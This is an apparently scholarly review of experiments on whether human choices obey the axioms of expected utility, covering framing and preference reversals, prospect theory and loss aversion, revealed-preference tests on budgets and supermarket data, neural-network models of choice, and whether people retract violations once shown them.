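In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome.

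The four axioms concern preferences between lotteries and implicitly treat a lottery as the same however someone describes it. If preferences depend on the description, we need a separate utility function for each wording, and we cannot predict a choice until we know how the person understood the question.

The disease problem has two weaknesses as evidence. Each student saw only one version, so the result compares groups and does not identify any student whose choice would have changed with the wording. Critics also point out that "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved.

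A problem about money from the 1979 paper avoids the ambiguity. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people that they had received 1,000 pounds and could have either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the 500. They told 68 others that they had received 2,000 and had to accept either a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between a total of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

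The result of the disease problem has held up well. In the 2014 Many Labs project, dozens of laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, including this one. They tested it on more than 6,000 people and found a clear effect, about half the size of the original.

### Choosing and pricing

If someone prefers one bet to another, she should also put a higher price on the bet she prefers. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this with pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

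Many people chose a safe bet over a long shot but asked a higher price for the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair of bets in which they had chosen the safe one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding as a problem for economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. In their 1979 experiment, some participants played for real money, under a pricing procedure that rewarded them for stating their true prices. Reversals became more common: among choices of the safe bet, 56% were followed by a higher price for the long shot without real money, and 70% with it. Among choices of the long shot, only 11% were followed by a higher price for the safe bet without real money, and 13% with it. Simple carelessness would not produce such a large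 difference between the two directions.

A preference reversal appears to show that someone's preferences form a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. If the prices are accurate, she finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3, finds $3 as good as the safe bet, and prefers the safe bet to the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cycles. In most cases, people had priced the long shot above the sum they would have accepted in a direct choice.

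People's answers about the Allais lotteries also depend on how the question is asked. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, asked people to choose between the lotteries, price them and rate how happy they would be with each, and the answers differed systematically between tasks. This complicates a recent dispute over the common-ratio effect, in which some researchers rely on choices and others on prices.

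### Transitivity

Tversky looked for circular preferences in a 1969 experiment with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

He showed the chances of winning as shaded parts of a circle, so that people could hardly see the difference in chances between neighbouring gambles. He expected people to choose the neighbour with the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is obvious, so he expected them to choose e over a, which would complete a cycle.

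Tversky selected eight of 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose in circles, and gave them each pair of options 20 times. For most of the eight, the options they chose more often in each pair formed a cycle. This suggests that some people choose in circles when the problem encourages it, but a sample selected this way could not show how common such choices are.

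In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that even these results did not establish circular preferences. The choices a person makes most often can form a cycle even if her preferences are never circular. For example, her tastes might vary so that on any occasion she is equally likely to rank three options in the order A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B. Each order is transitive, but she chooses A over B two times in three, and she chooses B over C and C over A just as often. Her most frequent choices therefore form a cycle like the one in the company board's votes.

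If people always choose by some transitive order, their choice frequencies must satisfy a weaker condition:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the condition holds. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found most of the data consistent with varying but transitive preferences.

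Choices can be consistent with transitivity even when the preferences behind them are not transitive. Someone who has a fixed circular preference and makes a mistake a third of the time would choose with the same frequencies as the woman with three orders, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish them. One recent method, described below, also uses the time people take to choose. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues report in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that a companion study using this method found violations of transitivity that noise cannot explain.

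### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain the Allais and framing results. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and weight them by a distorted version of the probabilities.

The textbook section *Prospect Theory* illustrates the reference point with Anthony, who has $1 million, and Betty, who has $4 million. Both can choose between owning $2 million for certain and an even chance of owning $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility function over wealth, they should make the same choice. According to prospect theory, Anthony sees a sure gain and will probably take it, while Betty sees a sure loss and will probably gamble.

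The 1992 version of the theory gives the value of a gain or loss x as

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 makes each extra pound matter slightly less than the one before. The figure 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, and it means that a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. For a single prize with probability p, the weight is

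w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All these figures are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students. For gains, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055, and a 99% chance has a weight of about 0.91. People therefore give too much weight to long shots and to the last step from near-certainty to certainty.

These numbers explain why someone would refuse a coin toss that wins 150 or loses 100, although it wins 25 on average.

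| | Value | Weight of 50% | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 150 | 82.2 | 0.421 | 34.6 |
| Lose 100 | −129.5 | 0.454 | −58.8 |
| Total | | | −24.2 |

The total is below zero, the value of not playing, so she refuses. She would need a prize of about 274 to accept. Loss aversion explains the refusal, because with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1 instead of 2.25, the total would be 8.5 and she would play.

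The same numbers reproduce the common-ratio effect. A prize of 4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as one of 3,000. In Problem 3, an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, compared with 1 for certainty, so the gamble is worth 0.78 times as much as the sure 3,000. In Problem 4, the weights for 20% and 25% are much closer together, at 0.26 and 0.29, so the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1.16 times as much as the 25% chance of 3,000.

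When a lottery has several prizes, the 1992 theory applies the function w to the chance of winning at least a given amount. If rolling a 2, 4 or 6 on a die pays that many dollars, the weight of the $6 prize is w(1/6), and the weight of the $4 prize is w(1/3) − w(1/6). Tversky and Kahneman made this change because the 1979 formula allowed a person to prefer a lottery that was plainly worse than another.

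Refusing the coin toss does not by itself violate any of the four axioms, which allow utility to depend on gains and losses and allow a strong dislike of risk. Refusal becomes a problem when economists assume that utility depends only on total wealth. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under this assumption, a risk-averse person who would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at any level of wealth would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even billions. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a utility function over wealth cannot explain why people refuse small bets.

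### Repeating the 1979 study in 19 countries

In the summer of 2019 an international team put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The team adjusted the sums to local incomes and, like the original experimenters, used imaginary money. With all countries combined, the results matched the originals on 16 of the 17 questions and on 12 of 13 comparisons between pairs of questions, which test prospect theory more directly. In every country, more people gambled when the question about 1,500 pounds described losses than when it described gains.

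Expected utility could account for about 44% of people's pairs of answers and prospect theory for 91%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards prospect theory, which is more flexible and whose inventors chose the questions to expose expected utility's failures. Still, nearly half of all pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility.

In the country-by-country analysis, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. In Problem 4, 51% of the 2019 participants took the 20% chance of the larger prize, down from 65% in 1979. The common-ratio effect survived because far fewer people gambled in Problem 3, but the majority preference no longer clearly reversed between the two problems.

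The least reliable finding was the reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk when they stand to gain seek it when they stand to lose. One test of it succeeded in only 16% of the countries, mainly because people were evenly divided in the choice between gains, so there was no overall preference to reverse. The sample was also young, and two-thirds had been to university.

### How common loss aversion is

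Estimates of loss aversion have fallen since 1992, although they mostly remain above 1. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two earlier reviews with lower figures, between 1.49 and 1.73 for 33 studies of consumers choosing brands and 1.31 for 17 studies of lotteries. With the other 1992 figures unchanged, the predicted choice in the coin toss to win 150 or lose 100 changes at a coefficient of about 1.32, so a person with a coefficient of 1.955 would refuse the toss and one with 1.31 would just accept it.

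A more serious doubt is about who takes part in the studies. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses money on average, but 60% accepted it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The 87 experts who forecast the results predicted the students' acceptance rate almost correctly but expected only 30% of the general public to accept. Of the experts themselves, 10% would have taken the bet.

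When no loss was possible, only 39% of the public preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so they were not simply fond of gambling. Chapman and colleagues also estimated each person's loss aversion separately from their general dislike of risk, using a program that chose each question based on their earlier answers. About half of the public were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses, compared with between 16% and 32% in the student samples.

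Earlier researchers could easily have missed strong loss tolerance, because detecting it requires offering bets that lose money on average, and many did not. One earlier survey of the general population, which reported a high median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.38, included 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. Chapman's results support the idea that people treat gains and losses differently, but not the usual claim that nearly everyone gives losses more weight.

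### Whether noise explains the common-ratio effect

Noise in people's choices can create a common-ratio effect even if their preferences satisfy independence. Suppose someone follows the logit choice rule, and the safe option's expected utility in a problem like Problem 3 is 2 higher than the gamble's. She chooses the safe option 88% of the time. Dividing the chances of winning by four divides the gap in expected utility by four, to 0.5, so she chooses the safer option only 62% of the time. An experimenter who merely compared 88% with 62% would wrongly conclude that she violates independence.

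In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking participants to state amounts of money. For example, a participant might state what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and what sum, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the two sums should be equal. Among 900 people online, the researchers found no systematic difference between the sums in the direction that the common-ratio effect would predict. They also gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the effect.

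In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) answer that noise distorts stated amounts too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money, and she should name 100, which has a utility of 10, in both tasks. If errors push her utility up or down by 2 in the first task, she names 144 or 64, which average 104. After the chances are divided by four, an error of the same size has four times the effect, so she names 324 or 4, which average 164. Her average answers differ even though she satisfies independence. In this example the distortion looks like a common-ratio effect, so it cannot explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, under some of the 2024 study's assumptions about noise, almost any pattern of amounts is compatible with expected utility.

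They recommend checking whether the majority choice changes. Under the logit rule, noise can move a person's choices closer to 50–50 but cannot make her choose the worse option more than half the time. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases.

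This standard works for one person but can mislead when applied to a group. Suppose 65 people in a hundred mildly prefer the safe option, with a utility gap of 1.5, and the other 35 strongly prefer the gamble, with a gap of 8. If everyone follows the logit rule, 53% of choices are for the safe option. Dividing the chances by four lowers that share to 43%. Most choices are now for the gamble, although nobody violates independence, because the people with mild preferences choose almost at random while the others still mostly gamble.

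Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that mixed groups can produce such figures, but they object that a test which allows for every possible mixture hardly ever detects a real violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments with choosers who followed prospect theory. That test rejected expected utility in 3 of them, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

Better data on individuals can resolve the difficulty. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times each. They paid out one choice for real and recorded how long each choice took. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of the pairs used to test for the Allais effects. But people generally decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times provide information about preferences that the choices alone do not. Suppose that, at every moment after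 a question appears, a student has already picked A in more of the repetitions than B. Then she must prefer A, under a very wide range of assumptions about noise. This condition identified a preference in 89% of cases.

Among students whose preferences they could identify in both problems, the common-ratio effect was large in all three sets of lotteries.

| Set of lotteries | Preferred the gamble over a certain prize | Preferred it after the chances were scaled down |
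|---|---|---|
| I | 9% | 61% |
| II | 12% | 65% |
| III | 14% | 52% |

The common-consequence effect appeared in two of the three sets and was smaller. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that noise could explain many older results, but it does not explain theirs.

It is unclear how widely the effects occur, because all three Zurich common-ratio sets were built to produce the classic pattern and other lotteries might not produce it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices of one imaginary person who follows prospect theory across 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. Her choices showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of them, always where the two options had similar average payoffs. In the rest, one option was usually so much better that scaling the chances did not change her choice.

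McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both Allais effects near the classic values. Over much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed.

They also found that people often prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. One problem offers $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $35. Another replaces the gamble with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. Independence implies that people should rank this mixture between the sure $27 and the full gamble, so nobody should prefer it to both. On average, people did prefer it to both, and no leading alternative to expected utility predicts this together with the other results. The new data count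 against prospect theory as well as independence.

### How secure the violations are

Preference reversals are the most secure finding. Economists who tried to refute the finding by adding monetary incentives strengthened it instead. The reversals also occur within individuals, who contradict themselves mostly in one direction. Framing effects are the next most secure finding. Laboratories in many countries have reproduced them, though the effects are usually smaller than first reported, and most of the studies compare groups that saw different wordings.

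Violations of independence are also real, and the repeated choices in Zurich show them in individuals. They rank lower because their direction depends on the prizes and chances, so we cannot predict how people will choose in a new problem just from knowing that they violate independence. The Ellsberg pattern ranks about the same. Many people avoid unknown odds, but a large minority prefers them, and familiarity with the subject can reverse the preference.

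The evidence against transitivity is weaker than the evidence against the other axioms. The best-known experiment used eight selected students, and most later data fit transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next. The new results from response times may change this, but they have yet to show that circular preferences are common outside problems designed to produce them. Transitivity also has the most convincing money-pump argument of any axiom. The departures that experimenters find most reliably are reversals and framing effects, which concern the more basic assumption that a person has one set of preferences to which the axioms can apply.

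## Human consistency in budgets, markets and large datasets

Allais, Kahneman and Tversky picked problems they expected people to answer inconsistently. Their results show that people can be inconsistent, but not how inconsistent they usually are. To find out, economists offer people many budgets at varying prices, or study their shopping records, and check whether any utility function fits their choices. Psychologists have collected choices between thousands of gambles and compared how well different theories predict them.

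### A test for any utility function

Suppose a shopper buys apples and bread in two different weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $4 | 3 apples, 3 loaves | $15 | $12 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and a dollar's worth of extra food, so her choice implies that she prefers the first basket. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and saved $3, so her choice implies that she prefers the second. If her tastes were the same in both weeks, no utility function fits these purchases.

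The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A basket x is revealed preferred to a basket y if the person chose x when y cost no more, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the person chose y.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the person could afford. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, this is equivalent to finding a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

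u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t)

For the shopper, one inequality gives u(2) − u(1) ≤ −λ(1), so the first basket has the higher utility. The other gives u(1) − u(2) ≤ −3λ(2), so the second basket has the higher utility, and no numbers can satisfy both inequalities.

With dozens of budgets, most people break GARP somewhere, so economists also measure how badly. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index. Under this measure, a person counts as having turned down a basket only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. The index is the largest e at which all contradictions disappear. Once e falls below 0.9, the shopper's budget for week 1 no longer covers the $9 basket, and one of the two conflicting preferences is gone. Her index is 0.9, which economists interpret as wasting up to 10% of her budget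 through inconsistency.

The index depends only on the choice in the contradiction where the rejected basket was closest in cost to the chosen one, so her score is unaffected by the other basket being 20% cheaper in week 2. Andrews, who reviews budget tests on language models and proposes using them in training, also notes that the index can equal 1 when GARP fails. This happens if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because any cut in the budget, however small, then removes the contradiction.

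A high consistency score means little unless the budgets make inconsistent choices possible. If a household's income rises every month and prices hardly move, the household can always afford its earlier baskets but could never have afforded its later ones before, so it cannot violate GARP whatever it buys. Researchers therefore often compare real scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random.

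### The Dutch panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands, and linked the consistency of their choices to their wealth. Each participant made 25 choices on a computer, dividing points between two accounts. One budget might allow 80 points in the first account, 60 in the second, or any mixture on the straight line between these. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts, each with equal probability, and the participant received 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

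The average index was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on 50 budgets, even though more budgets give more opportunities for contradiction. Choi and colleagues report that average scores were 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger people, 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, 2.6 points lower for people with less education than for those with more, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men.

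GARP is compatible with almost any preferences. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score because she acts as if only that account mattered. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the first is more expensive, she gives up a larger prize for an equally likely smaller one. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every decision, with the accounts swapped. When they tested all 50 decisions together, the average score fell to 0.733.

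They also compared household wealth with the score of the person who handled each household's finances. Among 517 households, an increase of one standard deviation in that score was associated with about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure (15% to 19% in other versions of the calculation). The result hardly changed when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk or conscientiousness. Scores on a short reasoning test were only weakly related to the index. Choi and colleagues conclude that the index reflects a general ability to make decisions. The data show only a correlation, but if their conclusion is right, the experiment measured an ability that also affects people's lives outside it.

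### Supermarket records

Shopping records show what people do with their own money in a familiar setting. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) used them to estimate how much a trader could extract from real households. In the case of the shopper above, a trader could buy her first basket at the week 2 prices for $12 and sell it to her at the week 1 prices for $10. He could buy her second basket at the week 1 prices for $9 and sell it to her at the week 2 prices for $15. He would lose $2 on the first basket and gain $6 on the second, for a profit of $4, or 16% of the $25 she spent. Unlike the efficiency index, this figure counts the gaps in both weeks.

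Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in an American city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into four-week periods. They found that 396 households broke GARP at least once. The typical violation was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent the average of $213.

Even this may overstate the inconsistency. The records gave shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons, and an apparent contradiction can disappear at the price actually paid. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as the typical coupon discount, none of the violations was big enough to rule out a perfectly consistent household. Their test rarely rejects consistency, so they repeated it with smaller errors. They had to cut the errors to a fifth of their original size before the test rejected consistency for about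 5% of the violations. Price errors are therefore a plausible explanation, though the test cannot show that they caused the violations.

Smaller households had more severe violations than larger ones. This counts against explaining the violations by differences in what family members want, which could produce cycles in the same way as voting on the company board. Violations were also more severe among older, poorer and less educated households, much as in the Dutch experiment.

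In a simulation, Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones, and only three or four of the 494 households violated GARP. Someone who splits her money at random still tends to buy less of whatever has become more expensive, which is often enough to satisfy GARP. So satisfying it on these budgets would have been weak evidence of careful choice.

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the same people in both settings. They took two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and invited those customers to make 22 choices like the ones in the Dutch study. The average index was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. These budgets did test consistency, since only 6.2% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9 on the supermarket budgets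 and 1.5% on the experimental ones.

A customer's score in one setting, however, did not predict her score in the other. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores were moderately correlated across tasks. The correlation was 0.41 between choices about risk and those about sharing money with a stranger, and 0.31 between choices about risk and those about food. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of skills rather than a single ability.

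This makes a general decision-making ability a less likely explanation for the Dutch study's link between scores and wealth, though it does not affect the link itself. Alternatively, the supermarket index may be a poor measure of any stable trait. The correlations between customers' scores for different foods, or for different pairs of years, were all below 0.2. They rose when Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about tastes, but the correlation with scores in the experiment stayed close to zero.

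### From some utility function to expected utility

Someone who passes GARP may still not be coherent in the sense of the four axioms. She can rank every affordable option consistently and still violate independence, or choose as if she had no fixed beliefs about the odds. In an experiment published in 2014, Ahn and colleagues asked people to divide each of 50 budgets among three accounts, only one of which would pay. The middle account had a known 1/3 chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Here are two possible choices.

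| | Left account | Middle account | Right account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: price per token | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 1: tokens bought | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Round 2: price per token | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2: tokens bought | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Both purchases cost 110. Each would have cost 130 at the other round's prices, so the person could not have afforded either one when she chose the other, and her choices satisfy GARP. But in round 1 she bought more of the middle account than of the left one, although the left one was cheaper. Under expected utility theory, this makes sense only if she thinks the left account has less than a 1/3 chance of paying. Her purchases in round 2 imply the same about the right account. The two chances would then total less than 2/3, but they must add up to exactly 2/3, so no expected utility function fits her choices, which follow Ellsberg's pattern in a budget setting.

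In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the choices of the 154 people in this experiment. Twenty satisfied GARP perfectly, but none fitted expected utility perfectly. Dembo and colleagues also calculated an efficiency index for each theory, which is the largest fraction of each budget at which a utility function of the kind the theory requires fits the person's choices. For expected utility, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2% for a broader class of theories that allow for a dislike of unknown odds. People's choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those of 168 others whom Dembo and colleagues had given the same kind of budgets with all the odds known.

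The result for known odds is harder to reconcile with the Allais experiments. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms of expected utility together. They found that, for the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small compared with departures from the more basic requirements of having a complete and transitive ranking and preferring better chances of larger prizes.

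This seems to reverse the conclusion from the laboratory, where evidence against transitivity was weaker than evidence against independence. Part of the difference comes from the method. A slip of the mouse can break GARP, and choices that break GARP cannot fit expected utility either, so the method counts the slip as a failure of ranking, not of independence. Randomly generated budgets may also rarely resemble the problems in which Allais effects are strong. The study shows that violations of independence cost people little in this kind of task, but it does not show that most participants had circular preferences.

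### Predicting choices between gambles

Expected utility could fail an exact test and still predict most choices well. With a large dataset, researchers can measure how well it predicts and how much better any rival theory could do. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

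Economists usually test expected utility theory with a particular formula for utility, so a poor fit may be due to the formula rather than the theory. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find the utility function that best fitted the data, keeping expected utility as the rule for valuing gambles. They then relaxed this rule in stages. They trained the models on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others, measuring accuracy as the share of problems in which a model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

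| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for the prizes | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any weighting of the probabilities | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | The value of a gamble may depend on the other gamble | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Switching between two utility functions and two weightings | 84.15% |

Expected utility comes within 3.5 percentage points of a network with almost no restrictions. Prospect theory improves on expected utility by less than one point, and the overweighting of small probabilities it describes was much weaker here than in the classic studies. Expected utility probably fits choices between random pairs of gambles better than choices in the classic problems, because one gamble in a random pair is often much better than the other. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models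 to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models to predict choices from the same dataset and to write out their reasoning. Expected value appeared in the reasoning for 6,495 problems, and prospect theory in the reasoning for 113.

The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. If each gamble has its own value, ranking by value can never produce a cycle, so context-dependent models are the first in the table that can violate transitivity. Their success does not establish that people violate it, because a context-dependent network can also learn how errors vary between problems. People may make fewer errors when one gamble is obviously better, whereas the expected utility model assumed that a given gap in utility always produces the same amount of noise. Problems with an obviously better gamble were among those where the network improved most on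 the simpler theories. The mixture of theories handles these problems separately, with a fixed probability that people choose a gamble whose outcomes are all worse.

The main results also concern groups, whose choices can look inconsistent even if each member's choices are consistent. Peterson and colleagues therefore adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, and its average squared error was still slightly lower than that of prospect theory (0.058 compared with 0.063).

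Later researchers have studied more than stated lotteries. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. They again found that a neural network predicted choices better than the leading theories.

Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, studied problems in which people have to work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities for themselves. Their 2,640 participants played a supplier who could advertise to one of two customers. In one problem, advertising would raise the first customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or the second customer's from 5% to 10%. People tended to choose the larger increase, which gives higher average sales. When the increases were equal, they favoured the customer who was already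 more likely to buy, which makes total sales less variable.

About half the participants also saw the resulting chances of making no sales, one sale or two. They could have calculated these chances themselves, and seeing them did not raise the average payoff of their choices, but it substantially changed what they chose. A theory that predicts choices between stated lotteries may therefore fail when the same lotteries are implicit in a practical problem.

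### General models of human behaviour

Some researchers now train a single model to predict behaviour across many kinds of task. The best known is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million responses by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) acknowledges that Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models for each task, but objects that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The objection also applies to utility. Centaur contains no explicit utility function, but its accuracy is no evidence that people lack one, since a flexible enough network could also learn to imitate a perfect utility maximiser.

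A predictive model can still help researchers find where a theory fails. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) trained a network on 8,831 problems from Peterson's dataset, then searched for sets of lotteries in which the network's predicted choices fit no increasing utility function, even without noise. Experimenters have to give the same lotteries to people to find out whether human choices violate the theory too.

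In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents proposed theories, designed experiments to decide between them and ran these on Centaur instead of volunteers. The researchers then tested the resulting theories against ten experiments with real participants and found that theories developed on simulated choices can generalise to people.

Predicting how people differ is harder. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, which predicts individual choices and the responses of whole populations, and also estimates psychological traits from a person's records. Across nine traits, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose language models. Even Chiron's correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people. According to *BehaviorBench*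 (2026), researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how well such models perform across tasks, contexts and populations, because most existing tests cover a narrow range of tasks.

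## Whether the human departures are mistakes

Defenders of the rational-agent model reply to these findings that people make mistakes, and that a better reasoner would make fewer. In the best-known example, Allais gave Savage some imaginary lotteries to choose between at a symposium in Paris in 1952, and Savage's choices broke the sure-thing principle of his own theory. Savage thought again, changed his choices, and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

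Calling a departure from the axioms a mistake requires some standard, and the argument is circular if the only standard is the axioms themselves. The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggests using the person's own judgment, by explaining to her how her choices conflict with the axioms and seeing whether she regrets them. Some problems also have a right answer that everyone accepts. If the departures are mistakes by either standard, experimenters should find that people retract their violations once they notice them, and that those who try harder or reason better come closer to the axioms. If experimenters don't find this, we have less reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be coherent.

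### Whether people retract

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They presented each rule as a program that could choose on the participant's behalf. The transitivity rule, for example, would automatically choose A over C for someone who had picked A over B and B over C. Anyone who rejected the rule would make that last choice herself. The participants then chose between lotteries selected to provoke violations. Afterward, they saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

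| Rule | Accepted it | Broke it, among those who accepted | Conflicts: changed choices to fit | Conflicts: dropped the rule | Conflicts: left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: choose the same way when asked again | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
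| Removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing an outcome that both lotteries share changes nothing | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

(In the remaining conflicts, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices without resolving the conflict. The number of questions varied between rules, so the violation rates are not comparable.)

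Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as a program that picks C over A in the transitivity example. Only 11% accepted these, so participants were not simply agreeing to everything. Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. This is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards.

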